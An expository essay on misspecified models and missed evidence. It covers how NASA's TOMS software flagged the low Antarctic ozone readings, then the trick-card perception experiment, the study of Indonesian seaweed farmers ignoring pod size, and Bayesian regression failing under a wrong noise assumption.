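where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the strengths of ozone's absorption at the two wavelengths and $\Omega$ is the total ozone. $S$ is the length of the light's slanting path down through the ozone and back, compared with a single vertical crossing. It is 2 when the Sun is overhead and the satellite looks straight down, and about 6.8 when the Sun is 10° above the horizon.

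The equation is only approximate because the reflected light also depends on the ozone profile, which is how the ozone is distributed with height. A few brightness readings can't determine a whole profile. Rodgers, Bhartia and colleagues point out in *Information Content of Ozone Retrieval Algorithms* that a real profile always has finer detail than an instrument can measure, so any method of recovering it must add some constraint. Total ozone is much easier to recover because most of the ozone lies above the air that reflects the light, so the profile's shape makes little difference. The shape matters more when the Sun is low, as it is during the Antarctic spring.

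The TOMS program used 21 standard profiles, which scientists had built mainly from balloon measurements. Three were for low latitudes, eight for middle latitudes and ten for high latitudes, at intervals of 50 Dobson units. The high-latitude set ran from 200 to 650 units. For each profile, the team had calculated in advance how much light would return to the satellite. The program then interpolated between these calculated values. If a measurement fell halfway between those for 250 and 300 units, the program reported 275.

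The program's model class consisted of the standard profiles and the blends between them, and it did not include the Antarctic atmosphere of October 1983. When a high-latitude result was below 180 or above 650 units, the program described by Fleig and colleagues gave the reading a quality flag of 9, the worst grade, and replaced the ozone amount with −999. It kept the $N$-values and recorded how many readings failed this check in each orbit.

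That guide covers the first year of data, and sources differ on the threshold used in 1983. Richard McPeters of NASA gave it as 180 units in a letter printed in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018) say only that the profiles ran from 200 to 650 units and the program flagged readings far outside this range because it could not process them reliably. Both accounts can be correct if the program extrapolated slightly below its lowest profile, as it did in the first year.

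### What scientists expected to find

By the time Nimbus-7 launched, chemists were worried about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigeration. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. According to Bhartia and McPeters, scientists expected to see the effect first about 40 kilometres up. There is little ozone at that height, so models predicted that the global total would fall by only about 1% a decade. Natural variation would hide a change that small for ten years or more.

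*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), which announced the loss, criticised how scientists had used these predictions. Many came from one-dimensional models, which represent the atmosphere as a single column of air, in this case at 30° north. Scientists often took the results as global estimates by default. Such a model could not show a loss confined to the polar regions.

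The program's lower limit had a separate origin. McPeters defended it by saying that nobody had reported a reliable measurement below 180 units before 1983. But the NASA team had no reason from the chemical models to expect a real drop that large, so an instrument fault seemed more likely.

### From the first low readings to the satellite maps

NASA had seen low readings over Antarctica before. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls that in the winter of 1978 he plotted where an earlier version of the program had failed on Nimbus-4 satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One kind of failure occurred when the ozone amount was below a lower limit, which he remembers as 200 units. His plot showed these failures mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without deciding what it meant.

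Kleespies considers this an early sign that ozone was being destroyed. That is doubtful, because UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* dates the steady decline over Halley, a British station on the Antarctic coast, to the late 1970s. The failures may have been caused by naturally low ozone or by measuring when the Sun was low. But they show that some of the ozone team knew well before 1983 that their method could fail over Antarctica.

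At Halley, the British Antarctic Survey measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground instrument that compares pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight that has passed through the ozone. Jon Shanklin took a new one there in the southern summer of 1981–82. In an interview with Norton (1999), *Jon Shanklin*, he describes running it beside the old one for two weeks. The new instrument had to stand outside at about −12°C, which revealed an error in its temperature correction. The two instruments agreed, so he had good reason to trust the low values that followed.

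On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre in Virginia to report values of around 200 units at Halley. He asked whether satellites confirmed them and whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico might be the cause. Wallops worked with balloons and rockets, while the Goddard centre in Maryland ran the satellite instruments. A Wallops official replied that the letter had been forwarded to a colleague, but Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that it led to contact with Goddard. In a comment on Gavin Schmidt's (2017) article, *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Shanklin says he also asked the NASA centre that coordinated satellite comparisons with the British stations and got no reply.

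Goddard could not have answered him that year. Its data processing was about nine months behind, because contaminants had dirtied the instruments' optics and its computers were slow. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, but McPeters gave July in an earlier letter, and Schmidt says August.

That month, the program flagged far more readings than usual for being too low. The team first suspected the satellite instrument, which had already run for several times its design life of one year, but its readings looked normal over the rest of the world. They then checked the low readings against data from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground station whose data they had. The Dobson instrument there had measured about 300 units, while the satellite had measured less than 180.

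The South Pole readings were wrong because the observers had used the wrong wavelength settings, and Walter Komhyr and colleagues withdrew the data in 1986. In 1984, however, the readings seemed to show that the satellite was at fault. Halley's readings would have supported the satellite, but the British Antarctic Survey did not send them to the world ozone archive in Canada, where NASA got its ground data. Bhartia and McPeters say that in October 1984 the South Pole station sent data directly to Goddard that confirmed the satellite results. In December the team submitted an abstract on the low ozone of October 1983 and 1984 for a conference in Prague the following August.

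Shigeru Chubachi had already found unusually low ozone in balloon measurements from Syowa, a Japanese Antarctic station, in 1982. He presented his results at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to another reader's comment on Schmidt's article, people there told him to check his instrument's calibration. His report appeared in conference proceedings and a Japanese polar journal, and few scientists noticed it. The University at Albany's *Measured Ozone Depletion* notes that the decline was smaller at Syowa than at Halley because Syowa is about 1,000 kilometres further north. Chubachi's report also covered only one year, which is too short to show a trend.

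Halley's record went back to the 1950s, and by 1984 the spring ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin says his plot of each spring's lowest values convinced his boss, Joseph Farman, that something was happening. Farman says in Norton's *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999) that he had treated slight downward trends in a 1977 paper as noise because the data from Halley and another British station disagreed. The British paper was published on 16 May 1985 (BAS Club, *Marking 40 years since the discovery of the ozone hole*, 2025).

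At the Prague conference that August, Pawan Bhartia showed a satellite map of the hole, which was the size of a continent. Richard Stolarski and colleagues published the satellite trend in August 1986, after the team added profiles with less ozone to the program. The lowest October average over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1979 and 1985, and the satellite readings above Halley agreed with the British ones.

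### Whether NASA missed the hole

The Lawrence Hall of Science school text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the familiar version, in which NASA scientists told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and so did not detect the low ones. OzDASL's *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole* notes that statisticians also use the story to warn students about discarding outliers. In the version that reached Pukelsheim, robust statistics, methods that reduce the influence of extreme values, were to blame. He could find nobody with first-hand knowledge of the story until he wrote to NASA.

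McPeters replied that the team had been studying the low values in July 1984 and that its software never simply threw data out. He traced the myth to an answer given on the American television programme *NOVA* by a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing ozone data at the time. McPeters said the answer was wrong.

Farman remembered it differently. In an oral history interview, which another reader quoted below Schmidt's article, he said that NASA's program had flagged about 70% of the October readings, but that nobody was looking because no one had set it up to report how much data it had set aside. But he also said that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985, before his paper came out, and had not deleted them.

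Bhartia and McPeters had an interest in showing that they had not missed the hole, so the Prague abstract is better evidence than their memories. If they submitted it in December 1984, as they say, they had found the low values before Farman's paper appeared in May 1985. Farman's recollection of January fits this date, and he had no reason to flatter NASA.

It is less clear how promptly the team acted. Bhartia and McPeters say they found the problem within hours and analysed it within days, but they are the only sources. The first-year program did count flagged readings, which weakens Farman's complaint, but the count was useful only if someone read it. NASA's accounts also differ in emphasis. McPeters writes in his letter that the team decided to report the data after finding no fault with them, and does not mention the confirmation from the South Pole. In an interview with Hansen (2012),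 *Discovering the ozone hole*, Bhartia says only that the team took its time and was highly confident by December 1984.

Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups more than excessive trust in an algorithm. That seems right for the delay after June 1984, since the British had measurements that could have settled the question and had asked NASA about them. But the limited range of the profiles was also a problem, because the program flagged a real loss of ozone the same way as a faulty reading.

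### Why flagging was better than deleting

TOMS made about 50 million ozone measurements a year, and transmission errors or noise inevitably corrupted some of them. A single impossibly low value was therefore probably a mistake, but random errors are unlikely to cluster over one continent in one season. The cluster of flags was like the pattern in the residuals when someone fits a straight line to a curve. If the program had deleted the low readings without counting them, the team would have had only an unexplained gap in the data.

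Because the $N$-values were stored, the team could also recalculate the ozone with different assumptions. It temporarily used profiles extrapolated from those for 200 and 250 units. For example, to get a profile for 150 units, the program could take the 200-unit profile and subtract, at each height, the difference between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles. Balloon measurements later showed that the extrapolated profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. The model class was still wrong, but it was now close enough to the truth that the first maps had only small errors in total ozone and showed the hole's basic pattern correctly.

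Flagging low readings can still mislead anyone who averages only the unflagged ones. Suppose that ozone across a region is spread evenly between 120 and 220 units, and that readings below 180 are flagged. The true average is 170, but the average of the unflagged readings is 200. If ozone then drops by 20 units everywhere, the true average falls to 150, while the unflagged average falls only to 190. The unflagged average can never fall below 180, however much ozone is lost.

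British scientists also rejected some surprising readings. Shanklin told Norton that he looked for simple mistakes, such as a typist reading a 1 as a 7 or an observer using local time instead of universal time. If he needed three mistakes to explain a reading, he did not try to correct it. But he could compare each observation with others from the same day and with the rest of a long record.

### Why a second instrument was needed

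The flags could not show whether the ozone or the instrument had changed, which is another case of Duhem's problem. The team could check the satellite data for faults, but repeating the calculation would reuse the same light measurements. A Dobson instrument on the ground also relies on ozone's absorption of ultraviolet light, but it has its own optics and does not use the satellite program's table of profiles. If both instruments measured very little ozone, a shared fault was unlikely.

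The South Pole readings for 1983 show that a second instrument can also be wrong. The team trusted that station because it had been reliable in the past and its readings were close to what scientists expected. A range check would not have caught the error, because 300 Dobson units is an ordinary value. With only two instruments in disagreement, it was natural to doubt the satellite, whose readings were more surprising. Readings from a third instrument, at Halley, would have shown that the satellite was probably right.

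The British also calibrated their instruments independently of the world standard. Farman told Norton that shipping an instrument thousands of miles for comparison could do more harm than good. Scientists at Halley instead calibrated theirs on site, by measuring how the sunlight changed as the Sun's height changed and the light passed through more or less air. An error in the world standard therefore could not have caused the decline in ozone measured at Halley. When the British compared their readings with those from TOMS day by day in 1986, the two agreed to within 1 or 2%.

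### The chemistry the models left out

The measurements did not explain the loss. Farman and colleagues suggested that the extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere especially sensitive to chlorine, through chlorine's effect on nitrogen oxides. Other scientists thought that ozone-poor air had risen from below, or that the cause was the roughly 11-year cycle in the Sun's activity. Halley's record counted against both alternatives. It covered more than one solar cycle, and Farman and colleagues found no change in winds or temperatures that would suggest different air movements. Any explanation also had to account for the hole's shape, which Stolarski reported in *Nimbus 7 SBUV/TOMS Measurements of the Springtime Antarctic Ozone Hole* was much the same as that of the polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses cold air over Antarctica in winter.

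The models that predicted a small loss included reactions between gases but not the reactions that occur on the surfaces of cloud particles. In the lower stratosphere, most of the chlorine from CFCs is normally locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not destroy ozone. During the Antarctic winter, the air becomes cold enough for clouds of ice and nitric acid to form there. In 1986, Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the two compounds react on the cloud particles:

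$$\mathrm{HCl + ClONO_2 \rightarrow Cl_2 + HNO_3}.$$

When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, which destroy ozone. The process needs both extreme cold and sunlight, which explains why the loss occurred over Antarctica in September and October. The process also implied changes in nitric acid and nitrogen dioxide that matched existing measurements.

An expedition to Antarctica in 1986 used ground instruments and balloons to investigate the cause. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the vortex and found that the air losing ozone had high levels of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine atoms react with ozone. Schmidt says the 1987 campaign provided definitive evidence for the chlorine explanation. Bhartia told Hansen that the British had been partly right. They had correctly blamed CFCs, but their proposed mechanism did not include the reactions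 on cloud particles.

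## What card viewers and seaweed farmers failed to notice

The Nimbus-7 program stored the light measurements behind every reading it rejected, so NASA could recalculate the ozone later. People rarely keep such a record of what they see, so if they misread an observation or never take note of it, they usually can't go back and check. Psychologists have used trick playing cards to study misreading, and economists have studied failure to take note among seaweed farmers in Indonesia.

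### A red six of spades

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe through a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a precisely timed fraction of a second. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Bruner and Postman could not get a card company to print these, so they made them with poster paint. They also repainted the normal red cards so that all the reds would match. They showed each card three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to one second, and after each exposure the student reported what they had seen. Two correct reports in a row counted as recognition.

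On average, students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had identified every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to identify about a tenth of the trick cards at one second.

Twenty-seven of the 28 students mistook a trick card for a normal one at least once. They called a red six of spades either the six of spades, as if it were black, or the six of hearts. Half the students also gave red trick cards a compromise colour, such as purple, brown, "rusty black" or black in red light. Only 15% did this with normal red cards, which had the same paint. Sixteen students became confused by a trick card at exposures that would have been ample for a normal one. One said at 300 milliseconds, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Nobody reacted this way to a normal card.

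Six students noticed a real discrepancy but did not understand it. They called a red spade a heart, or a black heart a spade, and complained that the symbols were upside down. They were right, since spades in the top row of a card point up and hearts point down. Four of the six later identified the card, and two never did. Other students noticed nothing. One called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row, and in six cases a student repeated an error of this kind more than 50 times, up to the longest exposure.

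Students recognized trick cards much faster after seeing a few of them. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognize the first trick card if it was the first card they saw, and 420 if they had seen normal cards before it. They needed 230 milliseconds after seeing one trick card, and 84 after two or three. (These figures are too high to average out at 114, so Bruner and Postman must have used more than one kind of average.) Practice with normal cards did not help, which suggests that students were learning to expect trick cards and not just getting used to the device. But Bruner and Postman admitted that their design did not cleanly separate the two effects.

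They concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect. But resistance may not be needed to explain the results. Suppose a viewer initially thinks that a black six of spades is 1,000 times as likely as a red one, and that each glimpse of a red one favours red by 10 to 1. After one glimpse, the odds are still 100 to 1 for black, and red becomes more likely only after four. If an earlier trick card has cut the starting odds to 10 to 1, two glimpses are enough. So even a viewer who weighed the evidence perfectly would be slower to recognise trick cards, and would speed up after seeing one. Horner and Tung (2011) re-examined the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists their result as mixed and quotes their statement that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation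 of resistance to incongruities".

Perfectly weighing the evidence does not explain why some students were still wrong after 50 exposures. Either they gave a red spade a probability of practically zero, or they had stopped checking the colour.

### Whether the students saw black or only said so

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that scientists' theories change what they see. If so, scientists cannot use observation to judge neutrally between theories. Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun circled the Earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed that the Earth moved, watching the dawn together. Their eyes receive the same light, but according to Hanson, Tycho sees the Sun rise and Kepler sees the horizon turn away from it.

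Thomas Kuhn used the card experiment as a model of how scientists come to notice anomalies, though he considered it suggestive, not proof. He pointed out that astronomers had recorded Uranus as a star at least 17 times between 1690 and 1781. When William Herschel noticed in 1781 that it was unusual, he took it for a comet.

Jerry Fodor replied in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) that most beliefs do not affect perception. His main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. People who know the lines are equal still see one as longer. Fodor accepted that perception relies on assumptions, but he thought these were largely built in and the same for everyone, so people with rival theories could still agree on what they saw.

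Paul Churchland answered in 1988 that built-in assumptions would make people agree without making them right. He also argued that perception can change with training. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adapt over days or weeks. Fodor countered that getting used to lenses is very different from having a theory alter one's vision, and this seems right. Adaptation shows that perception is flexible, but people adapt by moving about and handling things, not by learning optics.

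In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed experiments that claimed to show an effect of belief on perception. They argued that most had measured something else, such as judgement, memory, or where people directed their attention. In one example, people who recalled a bad deed rated a room as darker than people who recalled a good one. Firestone and Scholl had repeated this experiment with a scale made of grey patches instead of numbers. If bad memories made things look darker, the patches would have looked darker too, and the effect would have cancelled out. The effect remained, so the memories had probably changed people's answers and not their vision.

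Bruner and Postman's students spoke after the card had gone, so a student who reported a "six of spades" might have seen the red as black, seen red but dismissed or forgotten it, or paid attention only to the shape. The compromise reports are the best evidence that the colour looked different, but an unsure student might also choose an in-between word. Bruner and Postman cite an earlier experiment by Karl Duncker that did not rely on verbal reports. He cut a leaf and a donkey out of the same green felt, lit both with hidden red light, and asked people to match their colours on a wheel. They used 60 degrees of green for the leaf and 39 for the donkey. This result is harder to dismiss, though people could still have adjusted the wheel towards the colour they thought a leaf should be.

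The card experiment shows that expectations affect what people report, but not at what stage. A scientist's notebook entry would be wrong either way, but the stage matters for correcting it. If expectation changes only judgement or attention, asking "What colour was it?" or looking again may be enough, but if it changes how the object looks to the observer, the observer needs an instrument.

Attention could explain much of what the students did. In an ordinary pack, anyone who knows the suit also knows the colour, so there is no need to check both. Of the 27 students who reported trick cards as ordinary ones, 19 consistently relied on one feature, colour or shape. Attention can also fail with much larger objects and far longer viewing times. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) describes a study in which radiologists searched lung scans for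 cancerous nodules. Many missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, even when eye-tracking showed they had looked straight at it.

### What experienced farmers did not know

Unlike a viewer who can look again at a misread card, a farmer sees the results of his choices weeks later, and can connect the two only if he remembers what he did. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia, who had been growing the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers drive stakes into the shallow seabed and stretch lines between them. They cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie these to the lines, and harvest them after 35 to 40 days.

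The researchers asked 489 farmers about their methods. Almost all could say how far apart their lines were and what spacing and growing time were best. But 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best. Their practice matched their answers. The distance between pods varied little from farmer to farmer, with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, while pod size varied more, with a standard deviation of 27% of its 106-gram mean.

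To find out whether size mattered, the researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers. In one version, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual, and the team sorted the pods into small, medium and large before planting each size on a separate line. In the other, 52 farmers planted pods of set weights over a wider range, 15 or 20 centimetres apart. Each trial used about 300 pods. The farmers were present throughout, and saw or helped with the planting, weighing and recording.

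The best distance was 15 centimetres for 80% of the farmers who tested it, and most of them already used about that distance. Farmers had more to gain from changing pod size. In the sorting trial, the median farmer could expect to earn 7% more by moving from his average size to the best of the sizes he already cut, and 23% more by moving from the worst to the best. In the set-weight trial, the median gain over the farmer's usual average was 38%. No single recommendation would have suited everyone, because about half of the farmers in the sorting trial did best with their largest pods and about 30% with their smallest.

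These gains are projections from one growing cycle. Hanna and colleagues did not measure later yields or incomes, and they assumed that prices would stay the same even if everyone grew more. Picking the best-performing size from a single trial also tends to exaggerate its advantage, because its result is partly due to luck. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, since the differences in yield between pod sizes in the set-weight trial were statistically significant on every farmer's plot.

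### Why 18 years of harvests did not help

Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' ignorance with a model of attention. A crop's net value depends on many inputs, such as spacing, pod size and growing time:

$$y = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_N(x_N) + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_j$ is the level of input $j$, $f_j$ is its effect, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation such as weather. The farmer does not know the effects. He believes that input $j$ matters at all with probability $\pi_j$, and keeping track of it costs him an amount $e$ in time and effort. In a simplified version of the model, he tracks an input only if

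$$\pi_j G_j > e,$$

where $G_j$ is what he would expect to gain by finding the best level of an input that does matter.

Suppose a seaweed farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that pod size matters, that getting it right would then be worth 100 a season, and that tracking it would take effort he values at 5. The expected benefit is only 2, so he ignores pod size and cuts whatever sizes are convenient. At harvest he knows the yield of each plot but not the pod sizes that produced it. He therefore has no evidence that could change his 2% estimate, and he makes the same decision next season. He would do the same if the true benefit were 1,000, because he decides based on the benefit he expects. There is therefore no limit to how much he can lose, even when tracking pod size would take very little effort.

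A farmer who ignores pod size cuts pods of many different sizes, which is the variation someone would need to learn which size is best. The sorting trial did little more than record the sizes he was already planting. According to the model, a summary of his own data would be enough to correct him, but another season of the same experience would not.

This farmer's model is not structurally misspecified in the strict sense, because he gives some probability to the truth and would find it if he kept full records. He lacks usable data. Pod size is harder to recover than spacing, because at harvest he can still see the distance between pods but not their original size.

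### The trial and the summary

The model implies that farmers would learn little from taking part in a trial. The researchers checked this by surveying 231 farmers, including a control group that had not taken part. They then gave each trial farmer a table of his own plot's yields by pod size and explained which size had done best. About two months later they surveyed the farmers again.

After the trial alone, pods in the trial group were about 2 grams smaller than expected from the control group's pods, a difference well within chance. After the summary, they were about 7 grams larger than expected. This second estimate is only weakly significant, and it is not significant at the usual thresholds when the analysis allows for fixed differences between farmers. The evidence for a change between the two surveys is stronger. Pods grew by about 7 grams in the trial group and shrank by about 2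 grams in the control group, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003, or 0.015 with the stricter analysis). After the summary, trial farmers were 16 percentage points more likely than control farmers to say they had changed their methods, but they did not change the distance between pods.

An average is a poor measure here because some farmers needed larger pods and others needed smaller ones. A bigger problem for the model is that the summary had a significant effect on pod size only among farmers in the sorting trial, although those in the set-weight trial had more to gain.

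Hanna and colleagues consider several other explanations. Farmers might have been unable to do the calculations, but they had got the spacing right. They might have been unable to see size differences, but an average farmer's pods in the sorting trial ranged over 39 grams, about a third of their mean weight, and people can detect weight differences of about 2%. Farmers also knew that a summary was coming, so some may have waited for it. The researchers reply that anyone who thought size mattered would have wanted to use the results in the meantime.

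The farmers may also have treated the summary as advice. Someone sat down with each farmer and told him which size was best for him, and the study had no group that received only the recommendation, without the data. However, only about 10% of farmers had said beforehand that they would change their methods if the government or a charity recommended it, while about 40% said they would after seeing results from other plots.

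### Errors that people discover and errors they do not

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues extend the idea to people with structurally misspecified theories. These people attend only to information that seems useful under their theory, and they abandon the theory if what they notice becomes overwhelmingly more likely under an alternative. The model leaves out the separate problem of actions that limit the evidence, because people in it can see the results of choices they did not make.

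A patient takes a cold medicine that does nothing. Half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it. She is certain that untreated colds never clear up quickly, but she doesn't know how well the medicine works. She counts her quick recoveries when she takes it, finds that they happen half the time, and credits the medicine with all of them. She has no reason to count recoveries without it, because she thinks she already knows the answer. She can go on buying the medicine forever without noticing anything that contradicts her theory.

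Now suppose that she is unsure whether one in eight or one in four untreated colds clears up quickly. Both figures are wrong, but they are closer to the truth than zero. If the difference affects whether the medicine is worth buying, she has a reason to keep count, and she will find that half of her untreated colds clear up quickly, which fits neither figure. She would not discover the larger error of being sure that the figure is zero, because she would have no reason to count.

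The same reasoning implies that people are more likely to keep ignoring a distinction that matters than to keep drawing one that does not. Someone who believes that an oil reverses ageing only for some people has a reason to watch for results, and will eventually notice that there are none. But someone who has never considered that antibiotics work only on some infections has no reason to compare their effects on different infections.

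Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a 2022 experiment by Ignacio Esponda and colleagues, in which people repeatedly made predictions and saw the results. Many neglected the base rate, which is how common something is before any specific evidence comes in. Participants who were told some of the relevant probabilities were less likely to correct this mistake than those who had to learn everything from the results, because they paid less attention to the data and so were less likely to notice their error.

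The theory leaves out surprises that seize attention whether or not they seem useful. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues concede that people who had never heard of nuclear weapons would still notice a mushroom cloud, but argue that the evidence against a wrong theory is seldom so dramatic. It is usually a frequency or correlation across many ordinary events, and people can notice each event without adding them up. The theory also does not explain where the alternative to a wrong theory comes from. In most of the analysis, the alternative is the truth, which real people may not have thought of.

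### Whether ignoring pod size was rational

Nobody can track everything, and most of what people ignore is irrelevant. A farmer who recorded the tide, the temperature, the hour of planting and the tightness of every knot would have less time to farm. Economists who study rational inattention, an approach that Christopher Sims pioneered in 2003, treat attention as a scarce resource that people direct to where it is most useful. On this view, the farmers ignored pod size because learning about it was not worth the effort.

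Like standard models of rational inattention, the seaweed model of Hanna and colleagues assumes that the farmer does the best he can with his beliefs, but it differs on where those beliefs come from. The standard models assume that people already know which variables are worth watching, so the loss from ignoring one can never exceed the cost of attending to it. In the seaweed model, people have to find out which variables matter, and the loss has no such limit.

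The farmers' response to the summary fits both views, because a rationally inattentive farmer would also use information that someone else had collected. It is evidence against the idea that cutting pods to a particular size was too much trouble, since farmers who thought so would have had no reason to change. The size of the gains is better evidence about which view is right. Even the 7% gain from the sorting trial would recur at every harvest, several times a year, while most of the effort of finding the best size comes only once. It seems unlikely that this effort outweighed 18 years of such gains. But the researchers did not measure how much effort paying attention took, and the uncertainty range for the 7% gain extends down to about 3%, so the field data make full rational inattention unlikely without ruling it out.

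The data also do not show how the farmers came to ignore pod size. They may have judged it unimportant, as the model assumes, or never have considered it. Hanna and colleagues suggest that experience with other crops taught them to watch spacing but not seed size, but they did not test this. A survey that asked farmers which inputs they thought mattered, before anyone mentioned pods, could help settle the question.

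## Bayesian regression with a wrong noise assumption

Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, and a learner assumes each toss is independent of the others. After 100 tosses the learner has counted 50 heads, so it estimates that the probability of heads is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. This estimate is correct as a long-run frequency and gives no sign of the wrong assumption, but the learner still gives the next toss an even chance of heads, when anyone who noticed the pattern could predict it with certainty.

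The learner misses the pattern because it keeps only the count of heads. If the tosses were independent, their order would contain no information about the coin, and the learner could safely discard it. Similarly, the seaweed farmers lost track of pod size because they had no reason to think it mattered.

Anyone who has the full sequence can find the error with a runs test. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same result. A random ordering of 50 heads and 50 tails has 51 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The alternating coin produces 100 runs, about ten standard deviations above the average. Only two of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible orderings have that many.

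Regression models also contain an assumption about the noise around the curve, usually that it is equally large everywhere. If this assumption is wrong, a Bayesian learner can end up with a bad curve even though its model class contains a good one.

### Fifty points on the true line

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrated this with simulated data. In their simplest experiment, the true relationship was a flat line, $y = 0$. For each observation, they tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they drew $x$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to normally distributed noise centered on zero. If it landed tails, they set both $x$ and $y$ to zero. About half the observations were noisy, and the rest lay exactly on the true line.

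The learner considers polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, including the flat line, to which its prior gives substantial weight. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance at every $x$. The best fit this assumption allows is the flat line with a noise variance halfway between that of the easy points, which is zero, and that of the noisy ones.

With 100 observations, the learner's average curve was wiggly and predicted badly. About fifty of those observations were perfectly accurate points at (0, 0). When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them and refitted the model to the noisy half of the data, it did very well.

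Their main experiment replaced the powers of $x$ with 50 unrelated inputs, of which only the first four affected $y$. Half of the observations had noise with a variance of 1/20, and the other half were again all zeros. For comparison, they generated data in which every observation had noise with a variance of 1/40, so that the average noise was the same but the learner's assumption was correct. They ran each version 30 times and averaged the results.

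On the comparison data, standard Bayesian inference performed excellently. On the uneven data, the posterior moved towards models with many more inputs than the four that mattered, and for a while this got worse as the sample grew. The learner's average squared error stayed well above the best possible value, 1/40, until the sample was very large. The learner was also overconfident, since its actual squared error was larger than it predicted. Doubling the number of candidate inputs to 100 made almost no difference on the comparison data but greatly delayed the recovery on the uneven data.

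The learner eventually recovered, so the experiments do not prove that the error can last forever. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from the longer delay that a learner with an unlimited supply of inputs would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford proved a similar result in 2007, but for a more artificial problem.

The paper describes its own data as "evilly chosen", and real data rarely contain a large group of points with no noise. The effect persisted, on a smaller scale, when the easy points had a little noise or were placed elsewhere. In a preliminary study, Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in daily temperatures from Seattle airport and air pollution readings from London. The prior also matters. One recommended prior worked well when half of the points were easy, but failed when slightly more were.

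### Why the complicated models gained weight

A Bayesian learner predicts with a blend of hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Each polynomial in the class has the same noise level at every $x$, but the spread of a blend can vary with $x$. Flexible curves can pass close to the noisy points, so they leave less variation to explain as noise. They also have similar values at $x = 0$, where half of the data lie, and different values elsewhere. Their blend therefore makes a narrow prediction at zero and wide predictions elsewhere, which roughly matches the spread of the data.

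Bayesian updating rewards this heavily. Halving the width of a bell curve doubles its height at the centre. So if the blend's prediction at zero is half as wide as the flat line's, each point at (0, 0) doubles the odds in favour of the blend. Fifty such points multiply the odds by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, which can outweigh many poor predictions elsewhere. The complicated models gain weight because they are good collectively, although almost every curve among them is bad.

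Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because data given a higher probability can be encoded in fewer bits. In one run, the blend led the best single hypothesis by about 30 units of log-probability after about 90 observations. If the learner's model and prior had been right, a lead that large would have had a probability below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. The data were therefore overwhelming evidence that the model or prior was wrong, but a learner that only updates its posterior does not check for such evidence.

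A theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that, on average, the blend's log-probability score will be almost as good as that of the best single hypothesis, or better. This is usually because the posterior has settled near that hypothesis, but here the blend scored better than the hypothesis did. The bound that Vituri and Feder studied uses the same kind of score, so it would not limit squared error.

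Hypercompression is possible only when a blend of distributions in the class can be closer to the truth than any single member. It cannot happen in a convex class, which already contains every such blend. The class used in polynomial regression is not convex, even though the average of two polynomials is another polynomial. Its members are probability distributions, and a blend of two bell curves with different centres can have two peaks, which no member of the class has.

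### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)^{\eta}.$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged whatever the data. Statisticians call the result a tempered, fractional or power posterior. With $\eta = 0.4$, 100 observations carry about as much weight relative to the prior as 40 normally would.

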